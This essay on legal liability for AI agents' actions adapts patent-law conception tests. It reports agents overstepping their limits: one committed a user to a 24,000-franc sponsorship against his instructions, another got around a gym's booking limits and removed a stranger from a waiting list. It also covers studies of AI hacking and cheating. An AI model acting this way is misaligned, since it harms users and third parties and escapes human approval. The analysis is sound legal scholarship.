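# Dividing responsibility for an AI agent's actions among user, developer and agent

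## The parties, and the choices that make up an agent's act

An AI agent is an AI system that picks and takes steps towards a goal with limited supervision. Where a chatbot would draft an email for a person to send, an agent can send it, and can also book a flight or sign up for a service. When one of these steps does damage, someone has to bear the loss, but it is legally difficult to settle who. The person who set the goal often did not choose the steps, the company that built the agent did not know which goals people would give it, and nobody can sue the agent itself. A similar problem arises when an agent produces something good, such as a new drug, and someone wants to own it.

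Patent law, which has long dealt with a related problem, distinguishes between the person who names a problem, the person who has the idea that solves it, and the person who carries out that idea. This distinction might help a court decide who is responsible for an agent's act, and a small incident from January 2026 offers a way to test it.

### The Davos sponsorship

One evening that month, Sebastian Heyneman, the founder of a tiny San Francisco start-up, asked an AI agent to arrange for him to speak at the World Economic Forum, which brings business leaders and policymakers to Davos, Switzerland, each year. The fullest account is a New York Times report from March, which also ran as The Star's *AI agents* (2026). While Heyneman slept, the agent searched the internet for people connected with the event and texted them to try to negotiate a speaking spot, or at least coffee with people he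 wanted to meet. It succeeded after a long conversation with a businessman in Switzerland, but it also agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000) for a corporate sponsorship. This went against Heyneman's original instructions, and he did not have the money. When he told the organisers, they warned that they might shut him out altogether. Getting in eventually cost him nearly €4,000 (about $4,600).

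The agent was Tasklet, an automation platform from the San Francisco start-up Shortwave. Its founder, Andrew Lee, told the Times that people need a process for overseeing such systems, in which the agent can draft any number of emails but can't send one without checking first. In CBS News' *AI "agents" can do your shopping. Should you let them?*, he said that problems like Heyneman's can arise when a prompt gives the agent conflicting instructions, and that his company does not recommend agents for shopping yet. In the first comment, Lee attributes the failure to a missing check, which is at least partly a matter of how someone built or configured the product, and in the second to the user's wording.

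Neither account quotes Heyneman's prompt, and how responsibility should be divided depends heavily on what it said. He may have ruled out paying, set a budget that the agent overshot, or told the agent to get a slot at almost any cost in one line and to keep spending low in another.

The size of the loss is also less clear than the 24,000 francs suggests. The €4,000 bought Heyneman something he wanted, and attending might have cost him money anyway. *An entrepreneur's 13 hours in Davos jail* (Hoffman, 2026) gives Heyneman's account of another misfortune that week. Swiss police held him overnight after he left a prototype of his start-up's device, a black cube with wires coming out, unattended at a hotel party. They then banned him from Davos until the Friday evening, so he missed a roundtable for which he had paid €1,800. A court would leave this out of the reckoning because the agent had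 nothing to do with it. The people on the Swiss side may also have a complaint, since something that appeared to speak for Heyneman promised them 24,000 francs. Whether that promise bound him is first a question of contract law, separate from the question of who should bear the cost of the agent's having made it.

### Four choices

Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, analyses the Davos case as a problem of tort law and describes the general sequence of events when an agent acts. The user gives an instruction. The agent breaks it into subgoals, selects and runs tools, evaluates the results and sometimes revises the subgoals, for as many steps as the task takes. At any point, the agent's actions can differ from what the user meant or what the developer anticipated. Four choices in this sequence matter for responsibility.

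| Choice | In the Davos case | Who made it |
|---|---|---|
| Goal: the result the user asks for | A speaking slot, or at least meetings | Heyneman |
| Means: the steps towards it | Contacting people around the event, bargaining, taking a sponsorship | The agent |
| Execution: carrying out the steps | Sending the messages, including the agreement to pay | The agent |
| Approval: a person's consent to a step before it takes effect | None | Nobody |

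Yao's test suggests that the sponsorship was a means to Heyneman's goal rather than a new goal that the agent put in its place. A step is a means if a chain of subgoals or tool calls connects it to the user's objective in ordinary means-end terms, even if it is harmful and the user never authorised it. Sponsoring a conference is a common way to get on its stage. Yao contrasts this with a companion chatbot that drifts, over many conversations, into encouraging a vulnerable user to harm himself, when nothing he asked for leads to that step.

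An AI agent can choose a means and carry it out within seconds. A human assistant who decided that a sponsorship was the way in would probably take time to reconsider, or at least need time to arrange the payment. Distinguishing means from execution is still useful because a safeguard can be placed between them. Lee's rule about drafting and sending emails provides such a safeguard by letting the agent choose the means but requiring a person to approve the execution.

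Unlike the other choices, approval never happened in Davos, but somebody's decisions allowed the agent to agree to a five-figure payment without asking. Shortwave may have built Tasklet to send messages without confirmation, or it may have offered a confirmation setting that Heyneman switched off. It is unclear from the published accounts which happened. Either way, Heyneman told Hoffman that he had been among the top users of the AI coding tool Cursor the year before, with 43,000 agent runs, so a court could reasonably expect him to know that agents make mistakes.

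### Who the parties are

Heyneman was the *user*, the person or firm that gives the agent its goal or instructions. A *developer* trains the underlying model or builds the agent system around it. Shortwave is a developer because it built Tasklet, and so is any other company that trained Tasklet's language model. A *deployer* is a business that offers or runs an agent for others and configures it. Shortwave was also a deployer, since it offered Tasklet to customers.

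Roles depend on the choices a party makes, so one company can hold several. According to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, responsibility can fall on a model maker, a cloud provider, a company that customised and deployed the agent, and the user who gave it the task. A bank that builds an agent on a freely available model and gives it to its own staff is developer, deployer and user at once, though another firm trained the model. Individuals can also hold several roles. OpenClaw, the agent software that became popular with enthusiasts in early 2026, is open source, so anyone can download the code, change it and run it at home. A hobbyist who does so is a user and also makes the decisions about permissions that a deployer would normally make. A hobbyist who rewrites enough of the code begins to be a developer as well, and has fewer other people to hold responsible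 when things go wrong.

The *agent* is not a party in the legal sense, because an AI system is not a legal person and cannot own, owe or pay anything. Lawyers also use the word "agent" for a person who acts on another's behalf, such as an estate agent selling a house. Here, "legal agent" means such a person.

Stephen Thaler tested the ownership question by filing patent applications that named DABUS, an AI system he had developed, as the inventor. Mukherjee and Chang (2026) recount in *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* that patent offices and courts in the United States, Europe and the United Kingdom rejected the applications because an inventor must be a human being. South Africa, which does not examine applications in the same way, granted a patent naming DABUS. On liability, Mukherjee and Chang point out that American law defines legal agency as a relationship between two persons, so an AI system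 cannot strictly be anyone's legal agent or employee. The European Parliament suggested in 2017 that the European Commission consider a status of "electronic persons" for robots, but the suggestion did not create that status.

Any share of the blame that a court might assign to the agent must therefore fall on a person or a company, or else the victim bears that part of the loss. This matters a great deal in the Davos case, because the agent made two of the four choices, and those two caused the damage. California's AB 316, as Yao explains, bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from pleading the system's autonomy as a defence on its own, but the statute does not say how those defendants should divide liability.

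### Who gets a right, and who pays

A patent lets its owner stop others from making, using or selling an invention for a limited time, and this right initially belongs to the inventor. In the United States, the inventor is whoever *conceived* the invention, which roughly means the person who formed a definite idea of the complete, working thing. Suppose a hospital manager asks for a pump that never clogs, an engineer works out the full design, and a machinist builds it from the drawings. The engineer is the inventor. The manager only posed the problem, and the machinist carried out an idea that was already complete (patent lawyers call this *reduction to practice*). Several people can be joint inventors if each contributed enough to the conception, but no one can be partly an inventor.

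Tort law decides who pays damages for civil wrongs other than breach of contract. The usual claim is negligence, meaning that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and the failure caused the harm. Under *strict liability*, the victim does not have to prove carelessness. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that American courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if they see AI as socially useful. Victims would then have to show that a company was careless in its testing, release, monitoring or safeguards. More than one party can be at fault for the same harm, and a court can split the damages among them.

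The victim may be an outsider. Axios describes an Australian case in which a user wanted a place in a full fitness class. His agent allegedly broke into the booking system and gave him another customer's place. In the Davos case, the user himself lost money, so any carelessness on his part could reduce what he recovers.

### Borrowing the inventorship tests

Inventorship tests apply to dividing liability only by analogy, because patent law does not bind a court hearing a tort claim. It is unclear whether any court or legislature has used them this way, though scholars have come close to doing so. Yao sorts the Davos case by who controlled the "what" and who controlled the "how", which closely resembles patent law's distinction between posing a problem and solving it, but Yao takes the supporting law from independent contractors and employees. Mukherjee and Chang consider patents and torts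 together and conclude that tracing a result to its origin fails in both.

The case for trying the analogy starts from a weakness in tort law. In negligence cases, courts normally ask whether the harm was foreseeable. Yao argues that this is hard to apply to agents, because a developer cannot predict what a model will do with a particular new input and a user cannot predict the route an agent will take. One can reply that misbehaviour of this general type is foreseeable even if the instance is not. Yao accepts that this helps to establish a duty of care, but it does not tell a court how to divide fault between a user and a developer who both had one. The patent tests already separate goal, idea and execution, and they involve questions with fairly concrete answers, such as whether Heyneman had a paid sponsorship in mind when he typed his message, and whether anyone at Shortwave did.

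These tests exist to award rights, so it is doubtful that they can also assign liability. If no human being conceived an invention, no one gets a patent, but people can still use the invention. If no one is held responsible in tort, the victim bears the loss. Negligence is also very often a failure to think of something. A driver who pulls out without looking is liable for not considering the danger, and Shortwave might likewise be at fault because no one there thought about sponsorship contracts. So a finding about who conceived the harmful step cannot settle liability alone. At most, a court could use it to decide where to look for carelessness, which would still be useful.

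Mukherjee and Chang raise a more fundamental objection. An agent's path is partly random, depends on earlier exchanges, and adapts to the user's preferences. They argue that over a long collaboration, the human and machine contributions become impossible to separate, and that a log does not solve this because it records inputs and outputs but cannot show where an idea came from. They would give patents to the people who orchestrated and verified the work and brought it to a working form. They would cover harms through strict liability or no-fault compensation schemes.

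That argument is persuasive for a research agent that has worked back and forth with a scholar on a long report. It is weaker for Davos, where the user gave one instruction and was asleep during the events that mattered. The idea of a sponsorship seems to have come up during the night, either from the agent or, quite possibly, from the businessman it was bargaining with, and the messages should show which. Mukherjee and Chang also limit their rule to cases where the origin can't be determined even with reasonable record-keeping, which leaves room for tracing it when the records are good.

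They also acknowledge a more conservative approach, which is to develop better evidentiary tools so that courts can keep asking about fault. *Operational Agency* (2026) takes this approach. It places most of the responsibility on the developer when the user is naive. A malicious user's prompt can break the chain of causation, although the developer may still be partly responsible for making a tool that was so easy to exploit. Heyneman fits neither case, because he meant no harm and had run agents tens of thousands of times.

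## Conception: who had the definite idea

American patent courts often have to decide whether someone had an idea or only hoped to find one. The leading statement of their test is in *Burroughs Wellcome Co. v. Barr Laboratories, Inc.* (1994), decided by the Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals. The court defined conception as the formation in the inventor's mind of a "definite and permanent idea of the complete and operative invention". The inventor needs a particular solution to the problem, not just a general goal or research plan. The solution must also be clear enough that someone with ordinary skill in the field could carry it out without extensive research or experimentation. Courts also want evidence from the time that backs up the inventor's word, because nobody can inspect a past thought.

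### The AZT case

In mid-1984 scientists identified HIV as the cause of AIDS, and the drug company Burroughs Wellcome began to look for a treatment. It did not test compounds on live HIV, so it screened them against two mouse viruses of the same general type. That October Janet Rideout, one of its scientists, picked AZT and several other compounds for screening, and AZT worked well against both mouse viruses even at low concentrations. By 6 February 1985 the company had drafted a patent application for treating HIV patients with AZT, though it had not yet seen AZT work on HIV.

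Two days before that date, the company had sent a sample, labeled only "Compound S", to Samuel Broder's group at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency. The group could test drugs against live HIV in human cells. Broder's colleague Hiroaki Mitsuya ran the test in mid-February, and on 20 February Broder called the company to say that the compound was active against the virus.

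Years later two generic drug makers, Barr and Novopharm, argued that the NIH scientists were joint inventors. Barr had a licence from the government, which would have owned a share of the patents if that were true. The two companies said that, in a field as uncertain as HIV research, Burroughs Wellcome had only a hope until the NIH results came in.

The Federal Circuit rejected this view for five of the six patents. An inventor does not have to believe the invention will work, because testing it is part of reduction to practice. The draft application gave AZT's structure, explained how to make it into a medicine, and listed doses in line with those regulators eventually approved. The NIH test was brief and did not change the plan. The judges accepted that Broder and Mitsuya had used considerable skill and that the company hardly controlled their work, but held that this did not make them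 inventors of something others had already thought out.

The result would have been different if the plan had kept changing, because an idea is not yet definite and permanent if later experiments show that it was still changing. The court cited earlier cases about DNA that codes for a human protein, in which scientists could not conceive of the molecule before they knew its sequence. It also ruled against an inventor in a 2013 case about applying an antibiotic to the eye, because the early documents did not show that the inventor had the complete idea, according to *No Prior Conception Where Contemporaneous Disclosures Failed to Show Knowledge* in the National Law Review.

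Courts apply the test claim by claim. A patent's claims are the numbered sentences that define what its owner can stop others from doing, and for each claim one or more people must have had every element in mind. The sixth AZT patent, for example, claimed the use of AZT to raise a patient's count of T-cells, the white blood cells that HIV destroys. The trial judge had thought the rise an obvious consequence of suppressing the virus. The Federal Circuit sent the question back because the test is whether these inventors had actually thought of it, rather than whether a skilled person could have. Broder had testified that before the first patient study, nobody knew whether T-cells could recover.

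Judge Lourie dissented on this point, reasoning that the rise in T-cells was an inevitable result of the treatment and so belonged to whoever had conceived the treatment. He compared the majority's position to saying that giving aspirin to a person in pain is one invention and triggering aspirin's pain-relieving mechanism is another.

### When a machine has the idea

The test assumes that the idea was in a mind. Stephen Thaler's American patent applications for DABUS challenged this assumption. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), he maintained that he had contributed nothing to the conception of the two inventions, a food container and a flashing light, and that any skilled person could have built them from the system's output. If so, the output was as complete as the AZT draft, but no human being had the idea before the machine produced it. The patent office did not dispute Thaler's account, so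 the court never examined it. The judges decided only that "individual" in the Patent Act means a human being, and they expressly left open whether inventions people make with the help of AI can be patented.

The United States Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) has given two different answers to that question. The first, in its *Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2024), borrowed a test that courts use to decide whether several people are joint inventors. Under these *Pannu factors*, named after a 1998 case, each person must contribute significantly to the invention's conception or reduction to practice, make a contribution that is not insignificant compared with the whole invention, and do more than explain what is already well known. The office applied the factors to a single person working with an AI system and required that person to have contributed significantly to every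 claim. It added five principles for harder cases, such as a user who only describes a problem.

In November 2025 the USPTO withdrew its earlier guidance on AI-assisted inventions. Under its *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025), the Pannu factors apply only between people. An AI system cannot be a joint inventor, so the factors do not apply to a user who worked only with AI. The office now classes AI systems as instruments, like laboratory equipment or a research database, and asks whether the user conceived the invention in the ordinary sense, with knowledge of every limitation in the claim.

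This appears harder on the lone user, who used to need a significant part of the idea and now needs all of it. How much harder depends on whether she can conceive a design by understanding what the AI produced, which the guidance does not settle. The USPTO accepts that AI systems can "generate ideas" while remaining the tools of a human inventor. A user who reads a finished design on the screen and understands it completely has a definite idea of it in her mind, but it is doubtful that she formed it. Examiners presume that the people named on an application are the true inventors, so this question will probably reach the courts through disputes over patents already granted.

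### Germany, Switzerland and Britain

German and Swiss courts have also refused to accept DABUS as an inventor, but they require less of the human named instead. Germany's highest civil court, the Federal Court of Justice, held in *DABUS* (2024) that a human contribution is enough if it significantly influenced the overall success. The contribution need not be inventive in itself, and an applicant can name a human inventor even if he thinks the AI did most of the work. The court did not decide whether making or owning the system would be enough, or whether a person must do something closer to the invention, such as training the system for the purpose, starting the search or choosing among the results. It based the significant-influence standard on its case law on co-inventors, so the German approach resembles the one the USPTO abandoned a year later.

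Thaler succeeded in having the German application name him as the person who prompted DABUS to generate the invention. The Federal Court of Justice read this as describing DABUS as a means he had used. It did not find that he was the inventor, since the German patent office does not normally check such statements. The court rejected another version that named him but added to the description that an AI had created the invention, because that addition cast doubt on who the inventor was.

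The Swiss ruling goes further, because the judges looked at what Thaler had done. The Swiss Federal Administrative Court's *Artificial Intelligence is not an inventor* (2025) says that a person qualifies as an inventor by contributing substantially to the AI's processing of data, recognising the result as a patentable invention and applying for a patent. Züst, Ling and colleagues report in *AI cannot be an inventor* (2025) that Thaler met this standard because he had trained DABUS, supplied data, received the output and judged it patentable. None of these steps required him to have a food container in mind before DABUS produced one, so the Swiss threshold is lower than the American one, although the court left its exact level open.

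Under British law, the inventor is the "actual deviser" of the invention. The UK Supreme Court held in *Thaler v Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks* (2023) that this means the natural person who came up with the inventive concept, and that owning the machine is not enough. The judges said the outcome might well have been different if Thaler had claimed to be the inventor and to have used DABUS as a highly sophisticated tool. Two days after the judgment, he filed a form naming himself as the inventor, but attached a statement that DABUS had conceived the invention autonomously. A hearing officer rejected the form because Thaler had plainly never believed he was the inventor, according to the High Court's *Stephen Thaler v The Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks* (2025). Thaler appealed and lost. The judge called his attempt to name himself "obviously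 defective" in light of what he had said before, as quoted in Mondaq's *Thaler's AI patent application confirmed as deemed withdrawn in the UK*.

So the remark about a sophisticated tool reflects the British office's usual practice, like the German office's, of taking an applicant's word. It did not lower the British standard. Thaler's accounts are also hard to reconcile. He told the British office that DABUS had only general training and that the machine, rather than any person, had identified what was new about the container. The Swiss court, however, credited him with the training and with recognising the invention. A company sued over its agent would have reason to give the British version, because a tort defendant, unlike a patent applicant, gains by not having had the idea. A court in a tort case therefore could not take anyone's word about who had it.

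### A rule for acts

The American test translates into a rule for what agents do: *a person conceived an agent's act if, when giving the instruction, they had that act in mind so fully that only routine execution remained.*

A patent's claims state exactly what the invention is, but nobody writes an equivalent description of a harmful act in advance. The rule therefore needs a substitute for the claims, and who conceived the act depends on how it is described. Heyneman conceived the act in Davos if it was "trying to get Heyneman onto a stage", but apparently not if it was "promising 24,000 francs for a corporate sponsorship". A sensible description includes whatever made the act harmful, which here was the promise of money.

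Described that way, the act has no obvious conceiver. Heyneman had only a goal, to get a speaking slot, and the sponsorship went against his instructions. Very probably no one at Shortwave was thinking about Davos that night. The agent does not count, for the same reason that DABUS did not. The only human who might have had the definite idea is the businessman in Switzerland, if he suggested the sponsorship and named the price. He would then have conceived the deal, but he did nothing wrong in it, and conceiving an act can make someone liable only if it was wrong for that person to bring the act about.

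Suppose Heyneman had learned of the offer himself and told the agent to accept the 24,000-franc sponsorship that night. He would have conceived the act completely. The agent might still have needed skill to find the right person, settle the wording and get a reply before morning, but the NIH scientists also needed great skill, and that did not make the invention theirs. Heyneman would have no complaint against Shortwave about the cost, because the agent would have done what he told it to do.

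An instruction to buy a sponsorship if necessary, for up to 25,000 francs, is a harder case, because he would not have known the price or the seller. But the AZT draft was definite enough even though it gave a range of doses rather than a single dose. A spending limit works in much the same way, so a sponsorship within the limit would probably count as his idea. If he had told the agent to pay whatever it took, the price would be an element he never had in mind.

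The AZT decision requires both that the person had settled on a particular solution and that only routine execution remained. Without the first requirement, users could be credited with conceiving everything their agents do as agents improve. If an agent can easily get from "find me a slot at Davos" to a signed contract, one could say that only routine execution remained after Heyneman's first message. But that message stated only a goal, and a more capable agent does not turn a goal into a particular solution.

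The disagreement over T-cells also applies here. Suppose that Heyneman orders the sponsorship without thinking about how he will pay, and the organisers then threaten to shut him out. The majority's reasoning implies that he did not conceive that result, because it never crossed his mind, whereas Judge Lourie would attribute an inevitable consequence to whoever had the idea. The majority's approach may suit patents, where each claim is a separate piece of property. Lourie's seems better suited to liability, because a person who orders an act should answer for its inevitable consequences, even if he gave them no thought.

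A court could instead borrow the German standard and ask who significantly influenced the outcome. That would include Heyneman, who started the process, and probably Shortwave, which built the agent. But it would include almost everyone in almost every case, and it would differ little from asking who helped to cause the harm. The American test is more useful for dividing responsibility because it excludes most people.

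### Misuse and carelessness

The translated rule resembles the legal idea of intent. American tort law treats a consequence as intended if a person acted to bring it about or knew that it was substantially certain to follow. Conception concerns the act rather than the consequence, but someone who misuses an agent on purpose has usually both conceived the act and intended its consequence. If a user tells an agent to send a company's accounts department a forged invoice for $50,000 in the managing director's name, the user has conceived the fraud, even if the agent wrote a convincing message, chose a busy afternoon to send it and dealt with the replies. The user's doubts about whether the trick would work do not matter either, just as Burroughs Wellcome's doubts about AZT would not have mattered.

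The conception rule doesn't work for carelessness, because careless people often don't think of the danger at all. In the T-cell dispute, only the inventors' actual thoughts counted, not what a skilled person could have foreseen. Negligence depends largely on what a reasonable person would have foreseen, whatever the defendant had in mind. If conception were the only ground of liability, a developer could best avoid liability by never considering what its agent might do.

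The best reply is that conception does not have to be the only ground for responsibility. A court could treat a person who conceived a harmful act as more blameworthy than one who failed to prevent it, and then look for carelessness in the usual way. The distinction would matter in practice because American courts generally reserve punitive damages for conduct worse than ordinary carelessness, and liability insurance often excludes harm that the policyholder intended. In the Davos case, if a court found that neither Heyneman nor Shortwave conceived the promise, both would avoid the more serious kind of blame, but either could still have been careless.

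In simple cases, courts probably do not need the patent test because they already have the concept of intent. The test is more helpful when an agent has made dozens of choices between the instruction and the harm, and the defendant argues that those choices make the result the machine's doing. A court can then go through the elements of the harmful act, check which of them the user had in mind at the outset, and set aside the agent's skill in carrying them out.

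The translated rule would still be too lenient to a user who keeps his instructions vague on purpose. He might tell an agent to recover a debt by tomorrow, add that he does not care how, and expect it to do something illegal without having a particular crime in mind. Under the rule he conceived nothing, like Heyneman, though he is plainly more to blame. A court might find intent if he knew that a crime was practically certain. Otherwise it would have to rely on recklessness, which depends on the risks he knew he was taking when he left the means to the agent.

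## Setting a goal and leaving the means to the agent

Heyneman asked for a speaking slot and left the agent to work out how to get one. A lot of the trouble with agents seems to start this way. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports that across dozens of recent AI breaches, people set the objective and the agents improvised the means, sometimes in ways that neither users nor researchers had imagined. So it matters how much responsibility comes with setting a goal.

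Patent law gives no rights to someone who only states a goal, because a goal is not yet a particular solution. Patents exist to reward people who add to public knowledge, and someone who says that pumps should not clog has not taught anyone how to build a better pump. If stating a goal were enough, the first person to state it could claim a share of every later solution.

### The dog harness

*In re VerHoef* (Federal Circuit, 2018) concerned a dog harness. After surgery, Jeff VerHoef's dog Reilly dragged a hind paw and put his weight on its knuckles. A vet, Alycia Lamb, tried an underwater treadmill and then suggested a commercial harness, but neither solved the problem. VerHoef built his own version of the harness, which worked no better, and realised that it should attach to the dog's toes. "There has to be a way to connect the cord to the toes," he told Lamb. At the end of the appointment,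 she suggested a figure-eight strap that would fit around the toes and lower leg. VerHoef built it, and after some adjustments it worked.

The two applied for a patent together and then fell out. In December 2011 each filed a nearly identical application as sole inventor. The patent office rejected VerHoef's, and the Federal Circuit agreed. VerHoef admitted that the figure-eight loop was essential and that Lamb had thought of it, but he argued that he was still the only inventor because he had kept "intellectual domination" of the project and because Lamb had given her idea away freely. The judges found no case to support the second argument. For the first, he relied on a 1965 patent office decision about the stitching on a sanitary napkin, in which the man who ran the tests was still considered an inventor although others had supplied stitching patterns. But in that dispute nobody could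 establish who had first suggested the successful pattern, whereas VerHoef said in his own affidavit that the loop was Lamb's idea.

The court called Lamb a joint inventor with VerHoef, and the patent claim covered an elastic cord as well as the loop. VerHoef lost because an application has to name every inventor. The court did not hold that a person who spots a problem cannot be an inventor. But someone who had only told Lamb that the dog was dragging its paw would have had a much weaker case, because under the AZT decision a general goal or research plan is not enough.

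For agents, the more useful part of the case is probably the rejection of "intellectual domination", which the judges called vague. Supervising an agent closely does not mean that the user came up with its ideas, so a victim can't show that a user thought of a harmful step just by showing that the user was in charge. Being in charge may make the user liable for other reasons, but those reasons need a separate argument.

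### From a bare goal to a specification

Under the second of the five principles in the USPTO's 2024 guidance, a person who only presents a problem to an AI system may not be an inventor of what it produces. However, the way a person constructs a prompt for a specific problem to elicit a particular solution could count as a significant contribution. The office has withdrawn the guidance, but the point about only presenting a problem still holds because it restates case law. The point about prompts matters less under the stricter 2025 rule for lone users.

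For liability, the principle is still a good reminder that an instruction can contain more or less of the means. Suppose a user wants a place in a full fitness class, and the agent gets him one by cancelling a stranger's entry on the waiting list. The user could have given any of these instructions:

| Instruction | What the user chose | Did he conceive the cancellation? |
|---|---|---|
| "Get me into Tuesday's 7 a.m. class." | The goal | No |
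| "Get me in, but leave other people's bookings alone." | The goal and a limit | No, he ruled it out |
| "Get me in by moving me up the waiting list." | The goal and an intermediate step | Not the cancellation, though perhaps the queue-jumping |
| "Find a way to change the waiting list through the booking software, and use it to get me in." | The goal and a type of means | Doubtful: he had tampering in mind, but perhaps not this kind |
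| "Cancel the entry of whoever is first on the list." | The goal and the means | Yes |

An instruction can be long and still state only a goal. The USPTO's guidance cites a case in which an inventor hoped that genetically altered yeast would produce particles of a certain size. This did not count as conception, because the inventor did not show a definite understanding of whether or how the yeast would do so. Similarly, a user who asks for a particular instructor, a particular bike and a place near the window has described the result in detail without saying how to get it.

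A person may contribute almost nothing after naming the problem. Axios reports that Anthropic's Claude made a major advance on a 167-year-old mathematical problem in August 2026 after working through 650 failed ideas. The person overseeing it said he mostly offered encouragement, such as "keep going". If the result had been a patentable machine, he would have had difficulty claiming to be its inventor.

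### The fitness class

The table simplifies a real case, which ABC News reported on 10 August 2026. The fullest account is Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout*. An Australian man, "Andrew", asked his OpenClaw agent, reportedly running on Claude, to book his morning workouts. The agent got past the gym's limit on advance bookings and reserved places months ahead. Andrew then asked if it could also move him up a waiting list. The booking software did not properly check whether a customer was allowed to cancel another customer's place, so the agent removed the person at the top of the list. It told Andrew that it had "tested this" and that he had gone from fourth to third. He asked it to put the other person back, but it could not. He has since had the agent write to the software provider about the flaw.

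There is some reason for caution about this story. Andrew works for a company that sells AI products to other businesses, and many readers doubted his account. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the government agency responsible for cyber security, published a notice about the case the next day, but it relied on the ABC's report. The accounts also differ on what the stranger lost. Axios reported that the agent removed someone from the class itself, while more detailed accounts describe a place on the waiting list. If the detailed accounts are right, the removal did not get Andrew into the class.

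In his first request, Andrew asked only for his workouts to be booked. The agent itself chose to get around the limit on advance bookings.

The request about the waiting list is harder to classify. A person can move up a waiting list only if somebody above him leaves or drops back. Unless Andrew was thinking of something legitimate, such as a priority option for members, he was asking to go ahead of other people out of turn. He probably understood that, but he does not seem to have imagined that the agent would remove a stranger from the list, which is worse for the stranger than dropping back a place. According to the Directorate's notice, he did not explicitly approve the removal. It also matters whether he asked the agent to move him up, as Axios reports, or only whether it could. A human assistant who was asked whether it was possible would normally answer before doing anything.

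The conception rule therefore clears Andrew of responsibility for the worst part of what happened and attributes the choice to an agent that cannot pay damages. Other people contributed too. Andrew Kay, of the security company Illumio, told Information Age that the user's goal was the trigger, the AI's autonomy the accelerant and the broken authorisation the vulnerability. The company behind the booking software is not the agent's user, developer or deployer, but a court might well give it some of the blame.

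### How people judge the user

Jurors, who decide many American tort cases, may not reason like patent judges. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five online studies of how British and American adults judge such cases. Participants read a story about a user, Henry Brown, and an AI system that hacked hundreds of bank accounts, causing millions of dollars in losses. They rated each party from 0 to 100 on how much it had caused the loss, how much blame it deserved and how well it could have foreseen the outcome. They also rated how likely the loss would have been without each party. The ratings did not have to add up to 100, so they are not shares of the damages.

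In the first study, with 50 participants, Brown only asked the AI to "generate money quickly", and it decided on its own to hack the bank. Participants gave the AI an average of 80.4 for causing the loss and Brown 42.2. The gap was similar for blame (78.4 against 45) and foreseeability (67.9 against 38.1). Participants thought the loss fairly unlikely without Brown (38.3) and very unlikely without the AI (16.1). When they explained their answers, they most often mentioned intent and foreseeability (26% of responses), then the AI's autonomy (20%) and norm violations (18%).

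The second study compared three versions of the story, each read by just over 50 people. When Brown told the AI to get the money by infiltrating the bank's accounts, the order reversed, with Brown scoring 82 for causation and the AI 62.2. When he set only the goal, the AI scored higher again. The ratings hardly changed in the third version, where Brown only mentioned wanting money for a political campaign and the AI chose the goal as well. Setting the goal therefore added almost nothing to Brown's score compared with just mentioning that he wanted money. This is close to the patent rule, except that participants still gave him about 50 out of 100, while under patent law he would get nothing.

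The reversal is a little hard to interpret because the story in which Brown chose the hack called him "a malicious user", while the other two called him "a user". Some of the increase may come from that label.

Carro and Lagnado then swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the instruction and Brown did the hacking. When the AI told him only to generate money and he chose to hack the bank, he scored 92.7 for causation and the AI scored 27.4. So participants mostly held whoever chose the means responsible, but they judged the human more harshly. Brown scored higher than the AI had for making the same choice (92.7 against 79.5), and he had earlier scored higher for setting the same harmless goal (50.9 against 27.4). Even when the AI told Brown to hack the bank and he obeyed, he scored higher than the AI (84.4 against 56.3). Carro and Lagnado suggest that people expect a human to be able to refuse,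 but think an AI that follows orders has little choice.

The last two studies added a developer to the story or split the AI into a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out. These are the average ratings for causation, with the second study for comparison:

| Story | User | AI | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| User sets goal and means | 82.0 | 62.2 | – |
| User sets goal only | 50.9 | 79.5 | – |
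| AI sets goal and means | 48.0 | 78.1 | – |
| Goal and means, with developer | 85.7 | 54.3 | 77.9 |
| Goal only, with developer | 38.1 | 73.3 | 81.8 |
| Goal and means, AI split in two | 88.7 | Model 51.8, tool 56.7 | – |
| Goal only, AI split in two | 25.0 | Model 68.7, tool 78.4 | – |

In the developer study, the company either knew from testing that its system could suggest attacks on banks and released it anyway, or failed to test it properly. Participants blamed the company about equally in both cases, at 77.8 and 82.2. Including the company also reduced the blame on Brown. In the goal-only version, his average blame rating fell from 49.7 in the second study to 36.4, although his conduct was, if anything, worse. He had gone grocery shopping and left the AI unsupervised, even though the developer expected users to keep watch.

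When the AI was split into a model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out, the user's causation score in the goal-only story fell further, from 50.9 to 25, although he had done exactly the same thing. A lawyer defending a user would benefit from explaining to the jury in detail how an agent works. Participants also rated the tool higher than the model, which is the opposite of how patent law treats planning and execution.

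These findings all come from one fictional crime, and the comparisons between studies involve different groups of people. Participants also did not have to decide who should pay. Giving a machine 80 out of 100 for causing a loss is easy when the rating has no consequences. A juror who knew that the victim would otherwise go uncompensated might examine the role of the people involved more closely.

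### Reasons to stay vague

If people blame a user less for setting only a goal, a dishonest user has a reason to say as little as possible about the means. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested whether people cheat more when they can delegate this way, in 13 experiments across four main studies (*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Nature, 2025). In the basic task, people could profit by reporting a higher die roll than the one they had seen. Some reported the number themselves. Others delegated the reporting to a machine, for example by giving it biased or unbiased training data or by telling it whether to prioritise profit or honesty (*People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI*, Scientific American, 2025).

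About 5% of people were dishonest when they reported the rolls themselves, compared with 88% of those who delegated by setting a goal, according to Scientific American. An earlier version of the paper, *Experimental evidence that delegating to intelligent machines can increase dishonest behaviour*, reports that the effect held whether people chose to delegate or had to. That makes it unlikely that the difference arose only because people who were going to cheat anyway chose to delegate.

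Other experiments let people write instructions in ordinary language. One participant told the AI to do what it thought was right, but added that "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad", with a smiley. Under the conception rule, this participant could say they never told the AI to lie.

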